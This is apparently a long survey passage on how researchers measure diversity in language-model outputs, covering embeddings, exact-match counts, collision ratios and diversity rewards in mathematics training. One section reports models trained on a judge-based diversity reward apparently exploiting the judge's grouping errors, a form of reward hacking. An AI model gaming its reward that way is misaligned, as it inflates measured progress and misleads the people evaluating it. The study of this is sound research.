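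If every unclassifiable response expressed a different idea, the effective number of ideas would rise from roughly 8 with the plain request to between 19 and 24 with the reworded ones. This assumption is extreme, but it shows that the small rise from 3.34 to 3.99 is weak evidence that rewording adds few ideas. The evidence that the most common idea's share fell is stronger, because the fall appears even among the classifiable responses. Asking for originality therefore did make models rely less on their most common metaphor.

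Rewording did less to separate the models. The researchers averaged each model's embeddings and measured the distances between the averages. Four of the five requests reduced these distances by 3 to 12%, and the fifth increased them by 4%. The effective rank of the averages rose by 7 to 26% under all five requests, so the models differed in more directions. Each model became more varied, but the typical responses of different models stayed about as close as before, which matters to anyone combining models to gain variety.

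These results weaken the argument that the remedy must come from training. The failure of one sampling method, min-p, doesn't rule out others, and Jiang and colleagues did not test a change in training. Some of the researchers behind the reanalysis had also re-examined the human ratings collected by min-p's developers and found no gain in diversity over ordinary sampling. If they are right, it is unsurprising that min-p failed to solve the problem.

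A developer could add a request for originality behind the scenes, so users would not have to. However, Schaeffer and colleagues did not measure the quality of the reworded responses. Startling imagery may not help someone who wants a simple metaphor for a speech.

### What a second encoder can confirm

Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the rewording test with Google's EmbeddingGemma-300m. Each of the five reworded requests scored higher than the plain request in 80 to 92% of comparisons under OpenAI's encoder and 82 to 96% under Google's. The same request had the largest effect on individual models' responses and on the pooled responses. Under both encoders, the two-dimensional plot of the time metaphors leaves out most of the variation.

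This agreement makes it unlikely that the results come from a quirk of one encoder, but it doesn't show that either encoder measures ideas. Training on matching texts can lead both to make the same mistake of mixing wording with meaning. Measured diversity was much higher with both encoders after the rewording, but the labels were not enough to confirm that the number of ideas had increased.

*What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (Kwon and Zou, 2026) uses the same kind of check. Kwon and Zou gave 16 models short openings without a topic, such as "Actually," or "Let's break this down", and collected 256,000 continuations. A language model labelled the subject of each text, and Qwen3-Embedding-8B embedded all the texts for a map. They report that their main findings stayed the same when they changed the labelling model or the encoder.

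Changing the encoder could not have affected many of those findings, because they come from the labels. For example, GPT-OSS models wrote about programming in 27.1% of their texts, while the most common subject for Llama models was literature, at 9.1%. The encoder mainly affects the map, and almost any encoder would separate texts about code from texts about religion because their vocabularies differ so much. Distinguishing a new metaphor from a reworded one is much harder, so the stability of this map is weak evidence that the Hivemind results are stable too.

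Changing the encoder is more informative if the encoders respond to different things. When researchers compared human and AI essays with *emb-diversity*, they found almost no gap in diversity under an encoder for meaning and a large one under an encoder for style, which helps show what kind of difference is present. To find out whether a score measures ideas, researchers also need evidence from outside the embeddings, such as human judgments of whether two responses express the same idea. Schaeffer and colleagues recommend collecting these judgments for current encoders and the kinds of prompts people use, and using the results to set any similarity threshold.

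### The missing human answers

The reanalysis by Schaeffer and colleagues leaves open whether the hivemind is real. A fuller test would compare the models with people who answered the same prompts, but neither team has that baseline. The original paper's main concern is that repetitive AI writing could narrow human thought and expression, which depends partly on whether models are less varied than the people whose writing they might replace. People have compared time to a river since ancient times, so a model that does it constantly could be reproducing a common human preference or exaggerating it. The share of people who choose a river when given the same prompt would help show which.

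Schaeffer and colleagues tried to crowdsource human answers to three prompts, but did not use the submissions because they suspected that language models had written most of them. A credible human sample would now need a way to verify who wrote each answer, or might have to come from texts written before chatbots became common.

*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) cites work by Wenger and Kenett, who found that language models' answers to standard creativity tests were much more alike than people's, even after controlling for differences in response structure. This makes it more plausible that models are also less varied than people on everyday requests. But creativity tests call for inventive answers, while many of the WildChat users only wanted a serviceable tweet or a short description, and people might give fairly similar answers to those requests too.

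## Counting distinct answers without an embedding

Researchers can sort outputs into classes and count the classes instead of measuring distances between outputs. Schaeffer and colleagues did this for metaphors about time, and Shypula and colleagues did it for programs. The result depends on the rule for deciding when two outputs count as the same answer.

### One-word answers from 105 models

The simplest rule counts two answers as the same if they are the same word. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) applied this rule to 105 language models. It used 96 prompts, of which 95 had the form "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." and the other was an instruction to pick a word. Most models answered each prompt eight times at a requested temperature of 1.0, and the full set contained 78,348 usable answers. A program reduced each reply to one lower-case word and merged plurals and spelling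 variants.

In 28 of the 96 categories, a single word made up at least 80% of all answers. "Oak" was 95% of the trees, "hammer" 95% of the tools and "carrot" 92% of the vegetables. When the models could choose any English word, they picked "serendipity" 46% of the time. They weren't simply choosing the most common words. "Potato" is more common in writing than "carrot", but it made up only 4 of the 828 vegetable answers.

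For a human comparison, Parikh used lists that American undergraduates wrote around 2004. The students named as many members of a category as they could, and Parikh took each student's first answer. Twenty categories appear in both datasets.

| Measure | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer, average share over 20 categories | 69% | 36% |
| "Oak" among trees | 95% | 31% |
| "Orange" among fruits | 0.4% | 14% |
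| The United States among countries | 0.2% | 66% |
| Most common answer, one vote per model, 14 categories | 75% | 34% |
| Effective number of answers, one vote per model, 14 categories | 2.2 | 8.9 |

The models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of the 20 categories. The main exception was countries, where most students named their own.

The last two rows address a flaw in the others, which pool eight answers per model but only one per student. Pooling mixes agreement among a single model's answers with agreement between models. Parikh therefore also counted only each model's most frequent answer, but this removes the variety within a model's answers. A model that outputs "oak" 60% of the time and "elm" 40% is counted only as "oak". One random answer per model would have been closer to what the students gave. Many of the models are also successive releases from the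 same company, so the 105 models aren't independent respondents. The gap is large enough that these problems probably don't explain all of it, but its exact size is uncertain.

Embedding distances can reflect length and formatting, a problem that exact matching of one-word answers avoids. In a pilot, Parikh measured how far apart models' longer answers were in an embedding space. ERNIE 4.5 stood out as the most unusual model, but its answers were unusual mainly in length and formatting. When it had to reply in one word, every answer it gave was also given by at least one other model.

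The wording of the prompt still matters. When asked for a gemstone, models said "diamond" 30% of the time. In a rerun with 44 models that asked for "a precious stone", the wording the students had seen, the figure was 88%. The one-word limit also affects names. It made "Picasso" the most common painter, while models that could answer freely favoured Vincent van Gogh. The limit made almost no difference for trees.

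Exact matching can also count mistakes as variety. Phi-4, the most unusual model in the census, gave an answer unique to it 32% of the time. Parikh checked 22 of these answers and found 15 valid. Most of the other seven belonged to another category, such as "barometer" for a kind of weather.

Counting distinct answers can also mislead if it ignores how often each one appears. When asked for an unusual fruit, 44 models named 12 different fruits, compared with 4 for the plain request. But durian and rambutan together made up 78% of the answers, so much of the apparent gain came from fruits that few models named.

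### High-scoring lists that repeat

In the Divergent Association Task, a short creativity test, the test-taker tries to name ten words that are as different from one another as possible. The score is the mean cosine distance between the words' embeddings, multiplied by 100. Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues (2026), in *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models*, compared the scores of several models with those of 100,000 people.

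GPT-4 scored higher than people on average, but 70% of its lists contained "microscope" and 60% contained "elephant". The most common word among people, "car", appeared in 1.4% of their lists. A later version, GPT-4 Turbo, included "ocean" in more than 90% of its lists.

These results are compatible because the score compares words only within a list. A model that returned the same ten unrelated words a thousand times could have an excellent average score, so a high average is not evidence that a model's outputs are varied. Scoring each list separately makes sense for the test's original purpose, which was to measure one person's ability to connect distant ideas.

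The repetition also occurs in smaller models. Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026), in *CreativityNeuro*, tested six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Phi families. On average, a model's ten most common words made up 25.5% of all the words in its ten-word lists. "Galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among the thirty most common words in all three families. "Quasar" and "galaxy" were also among GPT-4's most common words in an earlier comparison with people, *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative*.

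Schapiro and colleagues then tried to make the models more creative by strengthening certain weights, which they chose by comparing the models' activity on creative and ordinary prompts. This improved the task scores and cut the favourites' share by 10.2 percentage points. The entropy of the vocabulary rose by 0.59, which they report as a 10% increase. The effective number of words, which is the exponential of the entropy, rose by 80%, since exp(0.59) is 1.8. The modified models also scored about three percentage points lower on a test of factual knowledge.

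Larger studies can still miss repetition between lists. Zhuo, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity*, collected 700 lists from each of 35 models and found that scores rose with model size, but by less and less. The score they analysed would be the same even if a model had returned one list 700 times.

The choice of summary statistic matters again once the words are pooled. *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) compared people and models on word association and found that one high-temperature setting of Gemini 2.5 had higher normalized entropy than people did. The paper cautions that a model can use its words more evenly while producing fewer rare ones.

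### Deciding when longer answers are the same

Two stories almost never match word for word, so longer texts need a looser rule for deciding when two outputs are the same. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) counts two outputs as different only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names therefore count as one.

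To apply this rule automatically, the researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of outputs and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. They then sampled ten outputs for each of 1,100 prompts from 20 models. A program compares each new output with a random member of every existing class. If the classifier finds a match, the output joins the first matching class, and otherwise it starts a new one. The score is the number of classes.

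The benchmark also has a utility score from 0 to 10 that combines diversity and quality. An output adds to the score only if it is the first in its class, and later outputs count less because a user may have stopped reading. The table shows four of the models, which date from 2024.

| Model | Classes in ten outputs | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
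| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |

The smallest model produced the most classes, but its low utility suggests that many of its answers were poor. The larger models could produce more variety when asked. When the researchers showed GPT-4o and two other models their earlier answers and asked for a different one, the models roughly matched the variety of eight human writers, who were the researchers.

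The classifier's mistakes distort the count by an amount that depends on how varied the outputs are. The paper gives the classifier's accuracy on 100 test pairs as 79% in the main text and 71% in an appendix. If all ten outputs are equivalent but the classifier wrongly separates a pair 10% of the time, and the errors are independent, the average count will be about 1.6 instead of 1. A score of 1.76 could therefore mean nearly complete collapse. If all ten outputs are different and the classifier wrongly merges a pair 10% of the time, the average count drops to about 7, because each new output has to avoid a false match with every existing class. Errors of this kind shrink the measured difference between collapsed and varied models.

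A single definition of "different" may also be too general. Jain and colleagues divide requests into eight types, each with its own definition. A request for the largest Spanish-speaking country calls for no variety, but answers to a request for any Spanish-speaking country should name different countries. Two riddles should differ in creative elements such as theme or tone, two pieces of advice in viewpoint, and two solutions to a mathematics problem in method.

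To test these definitions, the researchers showed 11 people 105 pairs of responses and asked whether a user would find the two in each pair meaningfully different. The table gives the rank correlation between several measures and the majority's judgment. The judges in the last row are three language models given the definition for the type of request.

| Measure | All pairs | Requests with several correct answers | Creative writing |
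|---|---|---|---|
| Different vocabulary | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Embedding distance | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| NoveltyBench's classifier | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.66 |
| Judges with a definition | 0.90–0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67–0.87 |

The embedding matched people's judgments better than NoveltyBench's classifier did, even on requests from NoveltyBench that have several correct answers. Sorting outputs into classes is therefore better than measuring distances only if the program assigns the classes correctly.

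The judges did best overall, but their advantage came mostly from simple cases, such as checking whether two replies name the same country. In creative writing, two of the three judges did worse than the embedding. Each type of request had only 15 pairs, so small score differences may be due to chance. Some of the pairs also came from prompts that used the same definitions to ask for variety, which probably made the differences easier for the judges to find.

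These definitions can also show when variety is harmful. For questions with one correct answer, higher temperatures and general requests for diversity led models to give about two different answers in five attempts, so at least one answer had to be wrong. Requests based on the type of task kept GPT-4o and two other commercial models to a single answer.

### Who chooses the classes

Jain and colleagues' definitions describe what a typical user would notice, but some people may care about differences that a typical user would overlook. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* proposes that users, evaluators and the communities an AI system affects should choose which differences count. They would specify the features they care about and a way to score each output from 0 to 1 on each feature.

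In the paper's example, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote very short love stories about a nurse, 201 from a plain request and 201 from each of four fixed openings. Three language models scored each story on four features. The table compares the plain request with one of the openings.

| Feature | Average score, plain request | Average score, story about "the nurse and his partner" |
|---|---|---|
| Male nurse | 0.017 | 0.867 |
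| Female nurse | 0.726 | 0.116 |
| Different-sex couple | 0.990 | 0.683 |
| Same-sex couple | 0.000 | 0.199 |

With the plain request, almost no story had a male nurse and none had a same-sex couple. Making the nurse male also made same-sex couples more common, although the prompt didn't ask for them. An embedding of whole stories might easily have missed both patterns.

The paper summarizes such results with an effective number. It divides each average by the sum of all four, then takes the exponential of the entropy. For the plain request, this gives about 2.1, which may not be the number of story types because one story can have both a female nurse and a different-sex couple. If every story had both, the formula would give exactly 2 even though all the stories were of one type. Counting combinations of features would give 1, so an effective number is easiest to interpret when each output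 belongs to only one class.

A chosen list of features also misses any variation in features that aren't on it. The nurse was almost always called Sarah, but none of the four scores would change if the model started using a hundred different names. Such a list makes the values behind a measurement visible, but someone still has to choose it, as the researcher did in the example. If developers chose the list after seeing the results, they could pick the features on which their own model looked varied. Fixing the list in advance, as Jo and Raghavan did with their measures, would prevent this, though it wouldn't settle disagreements between groups about what belongs on it.

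### How sample size changes the verdict

A small sample can fail to reveal both a model's most common answers and its rare ones. Suppose a model gives one of ten common answers half of the time, each equally often, and otherwise gives one of 10,000 rare answers at random. The table shows how many distinct answers to expect.

| Outputs sampled | Different answers | Share of the sample |
|---|---|---|
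| 10 | 9 | 90% |
| 200 | 110 | 55% |
| 20,000 | 6,331 | 32% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,010 | 1% |

With ten outputs, the model looks almost fully diverse. With a million outputs from the same model, one could call it extremely repetitive, because only 1% of them are new, or extremely varied, because it has given over 10,000 different answers. Its ordinary effective number of answers is about 630, but an estimate from a small sample would be too low.

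In *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) found this combination of wide range and heavy repetition in real outputs. They collected about 1.1 million poems from 16 open models, about 70,000 per model, covering 248 subjects and 15 forms such as haiku and sonnet.

Much of the writing was repetitive. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems, and Ministral models opened 16.8% of theirs with "in twilight's hush". But each model also rhymed between 3,794 and 6,929 different words. The most common 1% of rhyming pairs accounted for 31% to 50% of all uses, depending on the model. Matthews and Hamilton conclude that the models are capable of much more variety than they usually show, and that average similarity scores hide this.

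The number of rare words is weaker evidence of ability than it seems, because some of them are spelling errors or fragments of formatting, and many of the words that only Ministral used are French. The poems also answer about 70,000 different prompts, so many of a model's rarer rhymes may be due to changes in subject. The counts therefore don't show how much variety a user would get by repeating one request.

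Matthews and Hamilton also compare the models with 1,442 published human poems, in which the top 1% of rhyming pairs account for only 12% of uses. This statistic depends heavily on sample size. In the invented example, 200 outputs would contain 110 different answers, so the top 1% would be a single answer, covering less than a tenth of the outputs. In 20,000 outputs, the top 1% would be 63 answers, which would include all ten favourites and cover about half of the sample. The researchers acknowledge that the human sample is much smaller. A fairer test would draw 1,442 poems from each model on similar subjects.

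### Models that vary more than people

Low diversity is a fault only if the outputs should be more varied, and a model can also be too varied. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compare models with a target population:

collision ratio = chance that two model outputs match / chance that two human outputs match

A ratio above 1 means that the model repeats itself more than people repeat one another, and a ratio below 1 means that its answers are over-dispersed, or more varied than people's. If people split evenly between two survey answers, two people picked at random give the same answer half of the time. A model that gives one of those answers 90% of the time gives the same answer twice with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so its ratio is 0.82 / 0.5 = 1.64.

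Small human samples need a correction here too. If six of ten people say yes and four say no, adding the squared shares gives 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. This overestimates the population value because it includes the chance of drawing the same person twice. Skobelev and colleagues count only pairs of different people, which gives (6 × 5 + 4 × 3) / (10 × 9) = 0.47.

They asked four small open models to answer questions from three large social surveys as members of particular demographic groups. Three of the models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, so their answers were too uniform. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, was closer to the human level.

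The same models produced different results on programming problems. Whole programs rarely match, so the researchers replaced exact matches with a similarity score based on how many edits would turn one program's syntax tree into another's. Two Gemma models were again too uniform, but two Qwen models were more varied than the human programmers. The lowest of the four ratios was 0.74. The human programs were all accepted solutions, but the models' programs only had to be valid Python, so some of the Qwen models' extra variety may have come from wrong solutions.

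Whether the outputs counted as diverse or collapsed also depended on how many human examples the models had trained on. After training on a small number of survey answers, Qwen3.5-2B became much more repetitive, and its median ratio on one survey rose to 2.22. After training on more than about 3,000 answers, all four models stayed within 10% of the human level on all three surveys. On the programming problems, the Gemma and Qwen models started on opposite sides of a ratio of 1, and training moved both towards it.

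A model can have a collision ratio of 1 and still give different answers from people. In Parikh's data, 66% of the students named the United States when asked for a country. A model that named Japan 66% of the time and spread its other answers as the students did would have a ratio of exactly 1.

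## Mathematics training that varies the wording and narrows the methods

Developers can try to prevent repetitive outputs by rewarding a model for a high diversity score during training. But the model may raise that score more easily by rewording a solution than by using a new method. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* tested this in mathematics, where wording and method are easier to tell apart because every correct solution reaches the same answer.

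### What counts as a different approach

The paper studies *approach-level diversity*, the variation in strategy among correct solutions to one problem. Two solutions follow different approaches if they differ meaningfully in at least one of these respects:

- the mathematical tools, such as algebra or geometry
- the setup, such as defining an extra function or substituting directly
- the viewpoint, such as treating a shape through coordinates or through its angles and lengths

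Differences in notation, layout or level of detail don't count.

One of the study's problems gives a triangle with sides AB = 9, BC = 12 and AC = 15. A line from C cuts the angle there in half and meets AB at D, and the task is to find the length of CD. The paper prints six solutions by one model. All six use the rule that the line divides AB in the ratio 15 to 12, so AD = 5 and DB = 4. Here are two of the ways they continue:

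- **Length formula:** CD² = AC × BC × (1 − AB² / (AC + BC)²) = 180 × 8/9 = 160
- **Law of cosines:** cos A = 3/5, so CD² = 15² + 5² − 2 × 15 × 5 × 3/5 = 160

Both give CD = 4√10. They use different tools, but the length formula follows from the law of cosines, so a strict reader might count them as one approach. Four of the six solutions use the length formula, with different headings, letters and amounts of explanation. None uses the shortest route, which is to apply Pythagoras' theorem to the right angle at B and get CD² = 12² + 4² = 160.

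To test whether people could apply the definition, the researchers showed 80 pairs of correct solutions to 17 annotators with engineering-related degrees. Two annotators judged each pair, and they agreed 80% of the time. The set had equal numbers of same-approach and different-approach pairs, so guessing would have produced about 50% agreement. Agreement was 91% in algebra but only 67% in geometry and in counting and probability, so the definition is much harder to apply in some areas.

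For larger tests, GPT-5.2 grouped the solutions to each problem by approach. This judge matched the human labels on 68 of 80 pairs (85%). It matched 62 of the 64 labels on which both annotators had agreed, so it matched only 6 of the 16 where the researchers had settled a disagreement. The judge is reliable in clear cases, but its count of approaches can depend on how it treats unclear ones. The researchers instructed it to merge groups when in doubt, because early versions had separated solutions that differed only in notation or formatting.

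Some problems have just one reasonable method, so the researchers kept only problems with at least three approaches that a small model could carry out successfully. About 33% of the problems in MATH, a collection of competition problems, passed this filter, compared with 0.7% of the easier GSM8K problems and 49% of the harder OlympiadBench problems.

### Shared setup and rewording

Correct solutions to the same problem share a lot of text, such as the given facts, the first steps and the format of the answer. In the angle problem, every solution calculates AD and DB, which can make different approaches look alike. For the median problem, a word in one correct solution appeared on average in 61% of the correct solutions. When the researchers split the problems at this median, both word-pair distance and embedding distance were much worse at distinguishing approaches in the half with more shared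 text.

Rewording causes the opposite error by making solutions with the same approach look different. The researchers paraphrased solutions without changing the approach, for example by writing y = mx + b as mx − y + b = 0. On both metrics, even light rewording moved same-approach pairs further apart than different-approach pairs. The different-approach pairs kept their original wording, so this test shows that wording can affect the metrics more than method does, but not how often this happens.

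### From one approach to four

The researchers next tested whether each of five metrics gives a higher score to the set with more approaches. Each set had four correct solutions, divided as evenly as possible among its approaches. The metrics were word-pair distance, Self-BLEU, embedding distance, the share of distinct equations, and a method that uses a language model to break each solution into steps and then embeds the steps.

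All five did well when one set had a single approach and the other had two. They did much worse when the sets had two and three approaches, or three and four. The result was similar on OlympiadBench problems and with other encoders.

Part of this drop comes from the test's design. Four solutions form six pairs, and the table shows how many of those pairs contain two different approaches.

| Comparison | Solutions per approach, less diverse set | Solutions per approach, more diverse set | Different-approach pairs |
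|---|---|---|---|
| One approach or two | 4 | 2, 2 | 0 or 4 |
| Two approaches or three | 2, 2 | 2, 1, 1 | 4 or 5 |
| Three approaches or four | 2, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5 or 6 |

The first comparison changes four pairs, while the others change only one. Any metric that averages over pairs therefore has a much weaker signal to detect in those harder comparisons, even if it measures approaches fairly well.

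Testing individual pairs avoids this problem. The test is whether a different-approach pair has a larger distance than a same-approach pair. The metrics were roughly as accurate here as on the easiest set comparison, so they do contain some information about approaches. Embedding distance was the least accurate of the three metrics tested this way, for solutions from each of the three models. Breaking solutions into steps was no more accurate than comparing word pairs.

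### Rewards for looking different

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several solutions to a problem and a program checks the final answers. Training then makes the correct solutions more likely. GRPO, a common version of this method, compares each solution's reward with the rewards of the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

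If four of eight solutions are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1 and each wrong one has −1. Correct solutions get the same advantage whether they use one method or four, so the formula does nothing to preserve rare methods.

In *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe DIVER, a system that gives correct solutions a bonus for differing from the rest of the group. The textual bonus is the average of 1 minus the BLEU overlap with each of the other solutions. The equation bonus is the share of a solution's formulas that appear in no other solution, which they present as a sign of the underlying reasoning. If all eight solutions are correct, their rewards differ only by the bonus, and dividing by the standard deviation can turn small differences in wording into large advantages.

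*Rewarding the Rare* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why distinct equations are an unreliable sign of distinct reasoning. Two solutions to x² − 5x + 6 = 0 both use the quadratic formula, but one includes the line x = (5 ± √(25 − 24))/2 before simplifying, while the other starts with x = (5 ± 1)/2. Each could receive an equation bonus for its version of that line. A solution that factors the expression into (x − 2)(x − 3) uses a different method, but its bonus might be no larger.

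Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, reward the spread of the embeddings instead. Their method, DQO, measures spread with the determinant of the matrix of similarities between the solutions' embeddings. For two embeddings of length 1 at an angle θ, the determinant is 1 − cos²θ, which is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. They chose the determinant because average distance can be large even when the embeddings form a few tight clusters. When they trained a model to recommend cities, rewarding average distance produced mostly two cities, while rewarding the determinant produced a wider range. The reward still depends on an embedding, which may reflect wording as well as method.

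### What happened to the number of approaches

*Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* compared these rewards with ordinary GRPO. The researchers trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on MATH for 100 steps, then sampled 64 solutions to each of 150 problems. Their main measure is the expected number of different approaches among 16 correct solutions:

expected approaches = Σ [1 − C(M − nᵢ, 16) / C(M, 16)]

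Here M is the number of correct solutions, nᵢ is the number that use approach i, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that 16 randomly chosen solutions include none that use approach i. Suppose there are 64 correct solutions, and 60 use one approach, 3 use a second and 1 uses a third. The terms are 1, 0.585 and 0.25, so the expected number of approaches among 16 solutions is about 1.8, although 94% of the 64 solutions use the same approach.

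The table shows results for the 3B model. Accuracy is based on one attempt per OlympiadBench problem. The ± figures are standard deviations across three training runs.

| Training | Accuracy | Approaches, first run | Approaches, three runs | Approaches, first run, Claude as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 15.2% | 2.302 | not applicable | 2.129 |
| GRPO | 27.8% | 1.786 | 1.707 ± 0.091 | 1.791 |
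| DQO | 26.5% | 1.853 | 1.690 ± 0.141 | 1.766 |
| DIVER, textual reward | 28.2% | 1.519 | 1.613 ± 0.088 | 1.756 |
| DIVER, equation reward | 29.3% | 1.884 | 1.753 ± 0.124 | 1.712 |

Every kind of training reduced the number of approaches in all runs and under both judges. This included training with the textual reward, although that reward maintained the kind of diversity it measured.

The differences between the training methods are less certain. In the first run, the textual reward seems to have done more harm than GRPO, and the equation reward slightly less. Over three runs, the gap between the textual reward and GRPO shrinks to about one standard deviation. With Claude Sonnet 5 as judge, the equation reward falls from the best of the four methods to the worst. The evidence therefore shows that the diversity rewards failed to preserve the base model's range, but it does not show that they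 made the loss of range worse.

At 7B, the base model scored 1.956, the model trained with GRPO scored 1.761, and the models trained with the three diversity rewards scored between 1.508 and 1.573. Each figure comes from a single run. Both base models belong to one family and are small by current standards, so the size of the effect in larger models is unknown.

The measure counts only correct solutions, so the loss can't come simply from fewer wrong answers, as some of the diversity loss in other kinds of post-training does. But only the final answer has to be correct. Two of the six printed solutions to the angle problem passed despite putting the right angle at A instead of B. Some of the base model's extra approaches may therefore have contained faulty reasoning.

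The researchers also had to use only problems that every version of the 3B model, including the base, solved at least 16 times in 64 attempts. This makes the comparison fair but excludes harder problems, which more often allow several approaches.

### Where the extra textual diversity came from

Textual diversity rose between steps 25 and 100 of DIVER's training. To find the source, the researchers separated same-approach pairs from different-approach pairs, the same kind of split as in the formula for mean distance. The score can rise because same-approach pairs move apart, different-approach pairs move apart, or more pairs have different approaches. Same-approach pairs moving apart accounted for 80.6% of the gain.

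This confirms that most of the gain did not come from new approaches, but it doesn't show that training changed wording only within an approach. For example, if 80% of pairs shared an approach and rewording increased every distance by 0.10, same-approach pairs would account for 80% of the gain because they are more common.

The researchers compared sets of four solutions that all used one approach with sets that had two solutions from each of two approaches. During training with the equation reward, equation diversity rose sharply in the same-approach sets but stayed about the same in the mixed sets, so the model had learned to write more varied equations for the same method.

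### Whether more approaches are useful

Losing approaches would matter little if one good method were enough. To test whether it is, the researchers gave models written plans for different approaches and collected solutions that followed each plan. They formed sets of 16 solutions that covered one, two or four approaches, and took the most common answer in each set. Solutions were equally accurate on average across the sets, so any difference in the accuracy of the most common answer came from combining approaches.

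| Model | One approach | Two approaches | Four approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.1% | 62.9% | 64.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45.0% | 51.4% | 57.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 65.2% | 69.6% | 71.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini, using its own plans | 67.4% | 68.6% | 69.8% |

More approaches helped in every row, presumably because different methods lead to different mistakes, so the solutions are less likely to reach the same wrong answer. This is more direct evidence than a correlation between accuracy and embedding diversity, because the experiment varied the number of approaches while keeping the number of solutions fixed. The gain was smaller with plans GPT-4o-mini wrote for itself than with plans from GPT-5.2, which the researchers had filtered to keep only those a small model could follow to a correct answer.

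The benefit also depends on whether the model can carry out the alternative approaches. The researchers trained one model on examples that solved each problem by three approaches, and another on examples that presented a single approach in three formats. The first model was 11.7 percentage points more accurate on problems where it could use the alternative approaches. On 30 problems where it could not use them, the gain was 3.5 points and not statistically significant.

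### Rewarding the judge's groups

If text and equations are poor signs of a new approach, training can instead reward the approaches that a judge finds. The researchers had Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model, group the correct solutions by approach during training. Each solution in a group of size n earned a bonus of 1/√n. Eight solutions in one group would earn a total of 8 × 1/√8 = 2.8, and two groups of four would earn 4.0. The researchers also tried a smoothed version of this bonus and a steeper one of 1/n.

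They measured the results with the Qwen judge used in training and with GPT-5.2, which had no part in the training.

| Training | Approaches, GPT-5.2 | Approaches, Qwen judge |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.302 | 2.031 |
| GRPO | 1.786 | 1.702 |
| Judge reward, 1/√n | 1.426 | 1.657 |
| Judge reward, smoothed | 1.499 | 1.786 |
| Judge reward, 1/n | 1.492 | 1.708 |

With the 1/√n reward, the number of approaches fell by 38% from the base model according to GPT-5.2, but by only 18% according to the Qwen judge. With GRPO and no diversity reward, it fell by 22% and 16%, respectively. By GPT-5.2's count, rewarding the model for different approaches left it with fewer approaches than GRPO alone did.

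The researchers conclude that the model learned to exploit the judge's preferences. Any judge sometimes puts two solutions that share an approach in separate groups. The smaller groups earn those solutions larger bonuses, so training makes whatever caused the error more common. The change in the judges' relative scores supports this explanation. GPT-5.2 counted more approaches than the Qwen judge in the base and GRPO models, but fewer in all three models trained on the judge's reward.

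The models had little success exploiting the judge, however. Even by the Qwen judge's count, the 1/√n model had slightly fewer approaches than the GRPO model, and the other two had at most 5% more. The researchers don't identify the features that misled the judge, and they tested only the 3B model. A reward based on eight solutions at a time may also have been too noisy to teach the model new methods.

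### A similar reward with better results

*Rewarding the Rare* used a similar reward and reported success. A larger model from the same family grouped the solutions, and the researchers divided each solution's advantage by a power of its group's size. They measured Qwen2.5-7B's chance of solving a problem at least once in k attempts, averaged over values of k up to 64. On AIME, an American mathematics competition, this average was 0.131 before training, 0.116 after ordinary reinforcement learning, and 0.160 after training with this reward.

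A model can solve more problems in many attempts without using more methods. In the 3B experiments, DIVER's textual reward raised the share of problems solved within 32 attempts from 65.1% under GRPO to 66.5%, averaged over three runs, without increasing the number of approaches. *Rewarding the Rare* also reports that the model's uncertainty about the next token stayed higher, but it argues that variation between tokens is a poor guide to variation in strategy.

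The best evidence for new methods is a human check on 20 AIME problems. The researchers collected published solutions, merged those with the same core idea, and counted how many of the resulting methods appeared among the correct solutions in 32 attempts. The trained model covered more methods than the starting model on 4 problems and tied on the other 16. On one geometry problem, its correct solutions used all five known methods, while the starting model's used two.

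This check did not include a model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, so it can't isolate the effect of the reward. A model that solves a problem more often also has more chances to show a second method in 32 attempts. Comparing equal numbers of correct solutions, as in the 3B experiments, removes this advantage.

The two results may still be compatible. *Rewarding the Rare* started from a model already trained to follow instructions, used a larger judge and applied the reward differently. Its formula also reduces the penalty for a wrong solution if the method is common but not if it is rare, which could discourage rare methods that often fail. Testing both systems with the same independent judge and equal numbers of correct solutions would help explain the difference.

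### A reference set of human strategies

A judge that groups a model's solutions can't identify the methods the model never found. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) address this by using solutions that people had posted on Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics. They sorted the solutions to 80 competition problems into 217 strategies, an average of 2.7 per problem. They then asked four of the strongest models at the time to solve each problem using several distinct strategies.

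| Model | Valid strategies found | Share of the 217 human strategies found |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 184 | 69% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 152 | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 | 151 | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 110 | 46% |

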